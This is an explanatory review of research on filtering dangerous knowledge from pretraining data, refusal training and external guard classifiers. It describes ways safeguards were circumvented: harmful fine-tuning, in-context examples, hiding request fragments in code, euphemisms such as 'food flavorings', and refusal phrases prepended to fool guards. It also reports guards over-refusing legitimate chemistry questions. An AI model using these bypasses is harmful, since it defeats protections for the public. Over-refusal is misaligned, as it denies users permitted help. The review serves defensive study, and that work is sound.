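Anthropic is an exception. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment there in filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one on unfiltered data and the other on data from which a classifier had removed documents it scored as harmful.

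Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure it against the 25% that guessing would give:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The drop is real but small. The unfiltered model knew little to begin with, and filtering removed a third of its advantage over guessing. Performance on general knowledge, natural science, prose and code did not fall significantly.

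The filter did worse when the team added a second check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been the best classifier on their labelled test documents. Accuracy on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. The team suspects that the test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real pretraining text. The experiment measured only knowledge, so it provides no evidence about refusal.

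The Chinese company Moonshot has since filtered a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. The filtered model still did better than Moonshot's previous model. Hacking may be harder to filter out than virology, because a model that can write and debug software can presumably work out a good deal about breaking it.

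### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use facts given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts from the filtered subject. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

Many chatbots can search the web, so an attacker may not have to find the abstract. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupted the model's use of the subject even when the answer was in the prompt. But no defence worked when the team trained a model on the papers and then supplied the abstract.

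The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps control of its model. EleutherAI suggests connecting the model to a database of restricted facts only for trusted users.

Ignorance offers little protection if an attacker supplies the facts, so the model has to refuse for some other reason. These experiments could not show whether it would. The last phase of training included some examples of instructions and answers, but the team did no separate instruction tuning to turn the models into assistants. The team also scored each model on which answer it rated most likely, so the model had no way to refuse.

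### Knowledge and propensity

These results seem to conflict with the studies of toxic and harmful text, in which filtering sometimes made models harder to steer or easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of filtering remove different things.

In their terms, knowledge consists of precise facts, such as the steps of a laboratory method. These facts appear in a small share of documents, which a filter can remove. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with a harmful request. It requires no precise facts, and a model could learn it from many kinds of text. On this view, a filter can keep a model from learning how to alter a virus, but it can't reliably stop the model from trying to help someone who asks how to do it.

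The online post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a fine-tuning experiment that partly fits this view. The experimenters estimated how much each of 25,000 training documents influenced a given behaviour, removed the most influential 10%, and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing documents at random. Refusal was the exception, which suggests that it may depend more heavily on particular examples. However, poor estimates of influence could also explain the failures, and the experiment did not involve pretraining.

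A model needs both knowledge and willingness to carry out many harmful requests. Altering a virus takes a great deal of specialist knowledge, forging a prescription takes some because the forger has to know what a real one looks like, and writing a threatening message takes hardly any. Filtering training data should therefore protect most against technical harms and least against the frauds and threats that anyone could write.

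Refusal is a behavioral tendency. Even if a filter removes every fact about a weapon from the training data, the model may still try to answer questions about it, and may answer them wrongly.

### Retesting the Safety Pretraining models

O'Brien and colleagues tested their explanation on two models from Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. Both had been instruction-tuned, so they could refuse. The team attacked each model in several ways and then gave it 250 harmful requests. GPT-4o graded whether each reply complied and how correct and specific it was.

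One attack trained the models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this attack than the unfiltered one. Another attack put examples of harmful requests and answers in the prompt, and the filtered model was much more vulnerable to it. Circuit breaking protected both models.

The filter for general harmfulness therefore gave much weaker lasting protection than the biology filter, as the explanation predicts. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the distinction between knowledge and propensity caused this result. The biology models were four times larger, were trained on a different corpus and were tested on facts. The retest used a grade that mixed willingness with competence, and the team did not report what the filtered model knew about the subjects of the 250 requests. O'Brien and colleagues present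 their explanation as a hypothesis and warn against assuming that results from such small models apply to leading ones.

A cleaner test would be to remove one technical subject from the pretraining data, train the model as an assistant, and then measure what it knows about that subject and whether it refuses questions about it.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford came close to testing this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. These models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the forget domain, the subject that the filter should keep a model from learning. They used biology as a closely related subject that the model should still learn.

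The paper compared three filtering methods. Suppose a page contains the sentence "The nurse told Maria to insert the catheter before lunch", and a classifier marks "insert the catheter" as medical.

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Loss masking | The whole sentence | Every word except "insert the catheter" |
| Token removal | The sentence with markers in place of "insert the catheter" | The remaining words |
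| Document filtering | Nothing, if a classifier judges the whole page to be medical; otherwise the whole sentence | Whatever it reads |

Filtering by token is more precise than filtering by document. The document classifier labelled 18% of pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Many of the pages it kept also contained medical tokens, since only about 23% of all pages had none.

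Rathi and Radford measured ignorance by how little training compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one at predicting medical text. For the largest models, it would need about 1/7,000 of the full amount with token removal and 1/30 with document filtering. Both methods brought scores on two sets of medical exam questions close to chance. Performance in other subjects held up, except for a slight loss in biology with token removal.

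Token removal was also hard to undo. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the largest filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text as one treated with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. But the filter was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

Ignorance alone did not make the models refuse. After the models had ordinary chat training, Rathi and Radford asked them how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning. The model trained with loss masking answered that the causes were bullying and social media, and the one trained with token removal described dividing cells.

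### Teaching a model to refuse what it doesn't know

Rathi and Radford first checked whether the filtered models could recognise medical text. They trained a probe on each model's activations to separate medical tokens from others, using about two million labelled tokens. The probes for filtered models were only slightly less accurate than those for the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as the models grew. A filtered model therefore still has information that could mark a question as medical. But the probe learned from labelled medical examples, so its success doesn't show that the model would use this information without being taught to.

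Rathi and Radford then trained the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse commonly searched health questions in one sentence and to answer non-medical requests from the Alpaca collection normally. Alpaca's requests resemble the health questions in form, so the models could not easily tell the two apart by style. They repeated this training with three random seeds, tested the models on new questions from both collections, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals.

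| Pretraining | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of general requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Almost none |
| Document filtering | Only slightly above its rate for general requests | Nearly as frequent as for health questions |

A model that had read almost nothing about medicine learned to refuse medical questions better than one that had read a lot about it. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need to know a subject well to learn to refuse questions about it.

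The size of the advantage is less certain. A refusal rate can't exceed 100%, so if token removal doubled it, the unfiltered model refused no more than about half of the health questions. Longer or better refusal training might have closed the gap.

The failure of document filtering also depended on the form of the refusal. In another version of the experiment, the models learned to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. Token removal again did much better than no filter, and loss masking again made little difference. This time, though, the document-filtered model refused few general requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on health questions.

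The experiment tested only the case where medicine was missing from pretraining but the refusal training included many medical questions. The test questions came from the same collection. A developer who knows which subject the filter removed can write such refusal examples. The results don't show whether a model would refuse questions about a subject missing from both pretraining and refusal training, and the answers about botulism suggest that it might make something up.

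The models also did not have to judge harm, because they learned to decline every question on a topic, including whether lung cancer can be cured. A developer worried about weapons would want the model to refuse someone trying to make a virus more infectious and still help someone developing a vaccine.

### Why the rest of the document might matter

Rathi and Radford think refusal training mostly requires a filtered model to distinguish tokens it was trained on from tokens it wasn't. This would explain why token removal worked better than loss masking. With token removal, the model rarely or never reads a word such as "catheter", so its internal representation of the word presumably stays close to its random starting values. With loss masking, the model still reads the word and uses it to predict the rest of the sentence, so the word becomes partly familiar.

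They tested this explanation by fitting probes to small models to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. All the models separated either subject from non-medical text about equally well. But the token-filtered models were much worse than the others at telling the two medical subjects apart, as expected if they represented both as little more than unfamiliar text. A developer therefore couldn't easily teach such a model to refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer questions about another, though it would probably answer both badly anyway.

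The context around unfamiliar words might explain why the document-filtered model refused general requests, though the words themselves don't. For example, a news report might explain that a disease is spreading in a war zone because of poor sanitation. After token removal, the model can't read the name of the disease, but it still reads that a doctor is worried and that people need clean water. Learning what kind of text surrounds the missing words may help it recognise a health question.

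Document filtering deletes the whole report. Health questions may then look much like other requests that were rare in the model's training data, so training it to refuse health questions could make it refuse those other requests too. The model is also still trained on the medical words scattered through the remaining pages, which would make familiar and unfamiliar tokens harder to tell apart.

This account fits the sentence refusals, where both methods that keep the context avoided over-refusal. It fits the single-token refusals less well, because the document-filtered model had lost the same context and still separated the two kinds of request. Rathi and Radford did not vary the context independently of the medical words. They could do so by deleting harmless sentences from around the medical ones, then checking whether the model starts refusing ordinary requests.

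### Unfamiliar questions and harmful questions

A model that refuses a request because its words are unfamiliar has not recognised any harm, so it could make the same mistakes as a detector that flags unusual requests.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined how refusing out of ignorance relates to refusing because of harm in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In a typical set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for the private number of a real person. Each of these has a counterpart that the model should answer, such as a request for the number of a public office.

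The team used three open models and a version of each trained to refuse for both reasons. They compared the activations for refused and answerable prompts to find a refusal direction for each reason, much as Park and colleagues did for categories of harm. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they matched best.

The team then fitted probes to one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Guessing would give 50%.

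| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts and their counterparts | Unanswerable prompts and their counterparts | 80–86% |
| Unanswerable prompts and their counterparts | Harmful prompts and their counterparts | 58–63% |

A boundary trained to detect harm also detected ignorance fairly well, but one trained to detect ignorance was not much better than guessing at detecting harm. So if filtering and refusal training teach a model to decline whatever looks unfamiliar, that may do little to help it refuse harms it knows well.

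Son and colleagues did not study filtered models. They also kept only sets in which all six models refused and answered as intended, so their data leave out the cases where refusal fails.

### Knowing that something is dangerous and knowing how to do it

Someone can know that anthrax is deadly and that people have used it as a weapon without knowing how to produce it. Refusing to help with an anthrax attack requires only knowledge of the danger. A developer would therefore like a filter to remove instructions for producing anthrax from the training data but keep text about its dangers.

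| | Knows the method | Does not know the method |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the danger** | Can refuse, but can give real help if an attacker gets past the refusal | Can refuse, and has little to reveal if the refusal fails |
| **Does not know the danger** | May give real help | May make something up, or use a method supplied in the prompt |

Filtering with O'Brien and colleagues' word list may come close to producing the combination in the top right. The list contains technical terms that are rare in ordinary writing, so a newspaper article about an anthrax attack could pass the filter if it contained fewer than two of them. A model trained on the filtered data could then learn from the news that such attacks kill people without seeing the papers that explain the microbiology. The team did not test this, but they released their models, so other researchers could add ordinary safety training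 that leaves out biological weapons and check whether the models refuse plainly worded requests for help with one.

Token removal seems to have removed more knowledge. The model that described botulism as dividing cells lacked the fact that botulism is an illness, along with any knowledge of how to treat it. It could hardly refuse a question about poisoning someone with botulinum toxin on the grounds that the toxin is dangerous. A refusal would have to depend on other words in the request, such as "poison", or on training to refuse anything that looks medical.

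A filter could keep sentences saying that a toxin kills people and remove those explaining how to grow the bacteria that make it. This requires a finer judgement than deciding whether a token or document is medical, but it is possible in principle when the harmful method is long and technical.

For simpler harms, the warning and the method can be the same fact, as they were for the invented drugs in *Beyond Safe Data*. In those cases, a developer can't remove the method without also removing the warning.

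## Can the knowledge of what to refuse be held outside the model?

If a filtered model can't recognise a danger, its developer could add a separate guard that can. The developer would train the guard on material about the harm so that it could block dangerous requests and answers, and would keep that material out of the main model's training data. The best-tested guards protect ordinary models whose training data included the harms. Their results show how well a guard can recognise harm, but not how well it would work with a filtered model.

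### Training a guard from a written list

Anthropic's method starts from a "constitution", a list in plain language of the content to permit and the content to restrict. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used one to build guards against chemical weapons:

1. The team lists the categories. Purifying restricted chemicals is on the restricted list, for example, and school chemistry is on the permitted one.
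2. A language model trained only to be helpful, with no safety training, writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples and disguises some of them with known jailbreak techniques.
4. Two classifiers train on the results and on a stock of ordinary harmless text. One screens the user's request. The other scores the reply after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

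The developer writes a list of categories instead of thousands of examples, and can revise it when a new danger appears. But the harmful examples come from a language model that already knows about chemical weapons, so the method still needs a source of that knowledge.

The classifiers also use knowledge from pretraining. Sharma and colleagues built them from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the version with only pretraining worked best. The researchers suggest that safety training had given the model a conflicting idea of harm, such as treating every discussion of explosives as harmful, while this classifier was meant to cover only chemical weapons.

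### What the classifiers caught

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. After an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody had submitted an attack that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, which was far too much for real use.

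The team also ran a sample of the attackers' prompts through models with different safeguards. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and one with ordinary safety training to about 14%. Adding both classifiers reduced the rate to 0.5%. The rate was low even without safeguards, probably because attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the guard. Still, the classifiers stopped far more of these attacks than the model's own refusals did.

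A later version covered only chemical weapons and caused far fewer false alarms. The team tested it on 5,681 disguised requests that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training. With the classifiers, the model blocked more than 95% of these requests, compared with 14% without them. The 95% figure may be slightly high because the team used its jailbreak collection to set the classifiers' thresholds.

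The cost in false alarms depended on the subject:

| Harmless material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations on Anthropic's chat site | 0.38% more than without them |
| Users' chemistry conversations | 3.4% more than without them |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder science test | 26.05% |

An average over all traffic therefore understates how often people who ask about advanced chemistry are wrongly blocked. These errors generally became rarer when Sharma and colleagues used larger classifiers, and they conclude that the small ones didn't understand enough chemistry. Telling a hard exam question from weapons research takes expertise, so a classifier outside the model needs that expertise too.

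Including examples generated from the permitted half of the list also improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, even though their training data already contained ordinary harmless text. Xue and colleagues' matched harmless requests served a similar purpose in refusal training.

The permitted list also includes building a gun, running a phishing scam and making a fake identity card. Sharma and colleagues counted these as harmless for this classifier because they don't involve chemical weapons. A request to forge a prescription would presumably pass too, and the main model would have to refuse it itself. The 95% result therefore applies to new ways of disguising requests about a known harm. A developer who wanted the classifier to recognise every harm would have to list them all, which open-set recognition was meant to avoid.

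### A guard that reads the main model's activations

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two ways around the earlier guards. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a page of code, or have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its reply. The request and the reply could each look harmless alone, so the new classifier evaluates them together.

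In the final system, a probe on the main model's activations checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. It needs 3.5% as much extra computation as the earlier guards.

In a trial on a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% in the original paper, but their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is probably smaller than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%.

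Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious weakness. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four. This is encouraging, but one weakness is too few to establish how much safer the new system is.

On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the probe alone did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe did this well because the main model's activations already contained much of the information needed to recognise harm, so part of the knowledge this guard relies on is inside the model it protects.

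Filtering the main model's training data might weaken such a probe. Rathi and Radford's probes could still identify medical text in models that had read little medicine, so the filtered model would probably still contain some usable signal. But it is easier to recognise a conversation about medicine than to tell which medical questions are dangerous.

### Guards that read a policy

Other guards receive the rules at the time of use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models read a developer's policy, reason about it, and label a text accordingly. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for cases such as having too few examples to train a classifier for each risk. It could help with harms newer than the guard's training data, such as the invented drug "glimmer", because a developer could add a rule describing the drug as soon as it appeared.

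OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model classified texts under several policies at once. A model got a text right only if all its classifications of that text were correct. The 120b model got 46.3% of texts right and the 20b model 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a general model.

On two older collections of harmful and harmless text, the larger guard had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. F1, a version of the F-measure, doesn't show the false-alarm rate, and OpenAI doesn't report that rate separately. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better than a guard that reasons from the policy.

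*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a guard can learn from a written policy. It paired 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty. The simplest policies contained independent rules, and the next level added exceptions and conditions. The hardest policies had a similar structure but used invented concepts, so a guard could not rely on what it had already read about subjects such as fraud or privacy. The table shows how often each system identified exactly the rules a conversation broke.

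| System | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions added | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reading the whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, reading the whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, judging one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Judging one rule at a time removed most of the difficulty with exceptions, but not the difficulty with invented concepts. The fall from 42.3% to 8.0% overstates the drop in accuracy on individual rules, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If mistakes were independent, a guard that judged 97% of rules correctly would get all of 29 rules right about 41% of the time, and one that judged 93% correctly would get all of 33 rules right about 9% of the time.

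A measure that gives partial credit still shows a large decline. Among the rules that either the guard or the answer key marked as broken, the two disagreed on 13.6% before the rewriting and 32.0% after it. The rewritten policies were also somewhat longer, which may explain part of the decline. The result suggests that a policy works best when it connects a new case to something the guard has already learned. "Glimmer is an illegal drug" does this, but only for a guard that has learned about illegal drugs.

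Training on policies may not transfer well either. The 4-billion-parameter version of *AdaGuard* (2026), another guard that reads policies, was 89.30% accurate on its developers' test and 71.82% on an outside one, though the outside test may be harder. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding written policies to a guard's training raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test from the same collection but barely changed its scores on two other tests.

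### Restricting a model to approved tasks

A company that needs a model only for particular jobs could have it refuse everything else. The company would then have to describe those jobs, but might not have to describe harm. Yunis, Huo and colleagues tested this in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), using models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most of their methods also trained on requests to reject, unlike the typicality detector of Ganguly and colleagues.

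In one experiment, the approved tasks involved classifying or writing text, and the rejected examples came from mathematics and programming. In another, the team swapped the two groups. They then tested kinds of requests that were in neither group, such as general questions and recipe requests.

| Method | Text tasks approved: new kinds refused | Text tasks approved: approved requests refused | Mathematics and programming approved: new kinds refused | Mathematics and programming approved: approved requests refused |
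|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 42% | 10% | 28% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 28% | 1% | 52% | 0% |
| Circuit breaking | 79% | 10% | 96% | 16% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 91% | 19% | 93% | 4% |

Fine-tuned models refused nearly all requests of the kinds they had seen in training, but missed about half or more of the requests of new kinds. In separate experiments, fine-tuning worked better when the rejected examples covered more kinds of task, much as outlier exposure worked better with more varied outliers. The probe was far better at rejecting new kinds of request, but when the approved tasks were text tasks, it also rejected almost a fifth of legitimate requests.

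This approach suits a customer-service program better than a general chatbot, whose job has no clear limits. It also can't detect harmful requests that fall within an approved task. A model restricted to summarising documents could still summarise a guide to forging prescriptions.

### Guards on unfamiliar prompts

A guard trained on examples can recognise some categories of harm that those examples omit. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an experiment with WildGuardMix, a dataset that sorts unsafe prompts into 16 topics. The team left some topics out of training and tested the guard on them. Its performance dropped notably only on copyright violations, of which it caught 62.2%.

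This is more direct evidence about missing categories than the studies of shared components inside models provide. But every prompt in the left-out topics was unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The prompts also came from the same dataset as the training examples, so the two may have had a similar style.

Guard models can do much worse on prompts from a new source. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but 33.8% of the new ones.

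The comparison is uneven because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones (7%) were. A guard that approved everything would therefore have scored higher on the public prompts. This difference can't explain most of Qwen3Guard's decline. Even if all its errors on the public prompts were missed harms, it caught at least 85% of the harmful ones, compared with at most 49 of the 135 harmful new prompts (36%).

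Young suggests that the guards had trained on some of the public prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented a harmful request as academic research or company business. Testing the guards on new prompts written in the style of the public ones would help separate these explanations. In either case, a high score on the public prompts is poor evidence that a guard will recognise a harmful request phrased like ordinary office work.

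### When an apology hides the harm

Some guards rely on refusal wording, such as an apology, which has little to do with harm. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined the replies to harmful requests in the WildGuardMix dataset and found 10,651 refusals, all labelled harmless. The labels may all be correct, but a guard could learn from them that any reply containing an apology is safe.

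To test this, the team added refusal phrases such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. Without the added phrases, WildGuard-7B, which was trained on this dataset, classified 67% of the 282 replies as harmful. At least one of three refusal phrases changed its classification to harmless for 37.72% of the 282 replies, more than half of those it had classified as harmful. Neutral sentences, including one about the capital of France, did so for only 0.71%.

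Two guards trained on Aegis2, a dataset with more varied safe replies, were far less vulnerable. Refusal phrases changed their verdicts on about 5% of replies, only slightly more than neutral sentences did. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the data caused the difference, because the guards differ in other ways. The team also suppressed a small set of components in seven guards, which cut the average failure rate from 16.39% to 3.44%.

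Negative examples should therefore include harmful replies that begin with an apology. Without them, a guard can score well in training by learning to recognise refusals, but fail when a reply apologises and then gives harmful instructions.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Keeping safeguards outside the model lets a developer give different people different access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

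A vaccine laboratory can therefore get help that Anthropic withholds from the public. Filtering biology out of the pretraining data would have removed the knowledge for both the laboratory and the public. However, this arrangement requires the main model to have the knowledge, so anyone who got past Fable's safeguards or stole the model's parameters could use that knowledge.

EleutherAI's proposal for a database of restricted facts would also give trusted users more access, but it would keep both the facts and the safeguards outside the model.

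### The filter also has to recognise harm

A developer who filters training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model needs a filter that can identify which text to remove. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier on labelled documents to identify such text in biology. The filter therefore needs negative examples even if the main model is never trained on any.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight approaches to keeping harmful text out. Toxicity classifiers learn from examples of abusive language, while word lists and website blocklists contain words and sites that someone has already identified as harmful. Quality filters instead discard pages that differ too much from trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Some developers select only authoritative sources, follow links that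 Reddit users have approved, involve people in choosing the data, or apply an internal safety policy. Most of the recent reports don't give enough detail for others to reproduce the filtering.

Like a chatbot, these filters can either accept or reject unfamiliar input by default. A word list keeps everything except recognised harms, while a quality filter discards everything that doesn't resemble approved text.

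Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on samples of web pages and measured how many sentences naming particular people each one removed. They grouped the people by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table covers five of the seven filters.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
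|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText, pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The profanity classifier removed sentences about Western women about four times as often as sentences about Western men. Women were about 21% of the people named before filtering, so this made an existing imbalance worse. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering increases the under-representation of vulnerable groups. Their figures support this for women under the word lists and most of the toxicity classifiers, but the quality filters removed a larger share of the sentences about men than of those about women.

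The removal rates don't show whether the filters were wrong. Web pages may contain more abuse of women than of men, and a filter that removed only abuse would then remove more sentences about women than about men. But a word list would also remove news reports that quote the abuse to condemn it.

A filter can also fail by letting harmful examples through. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

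### What separation relocates and what it removes

A developer who keeps knowledge of harm out of the main model still needs it elsewhere in the system. It may be in a written list, in the model that generates examples from that list, in a guard's pretraining, or in the labels used to build a filter. Any gaps in the knowledge move with it. If nobody put forged prescriptions on the list, the guard may miss them, just as a safety-trained model might.

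Keeping this knowledge in a separate guard model can remove one way for dangerous information to leak. If the main model never learned how to make a weapon, it can't explain how when the guard fails. The guard may know the method, but it only has to return a score, as one of Anthropic's classifiers does. A guard that can write text is less secure. Young found that two of the ten guards sometimes produced harmful content instead of judging it.

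This protection also depends on who runs the system. A company that hosts its own model can require every conversation to pass through a guard, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the guard out. The only protection left is then the model's refusals and any gaps in its knowledge of how to cause harm.

Since ignorance gives little protection against threats and simple frauds, the main model still needs to refuse those requests when the guard misses them.
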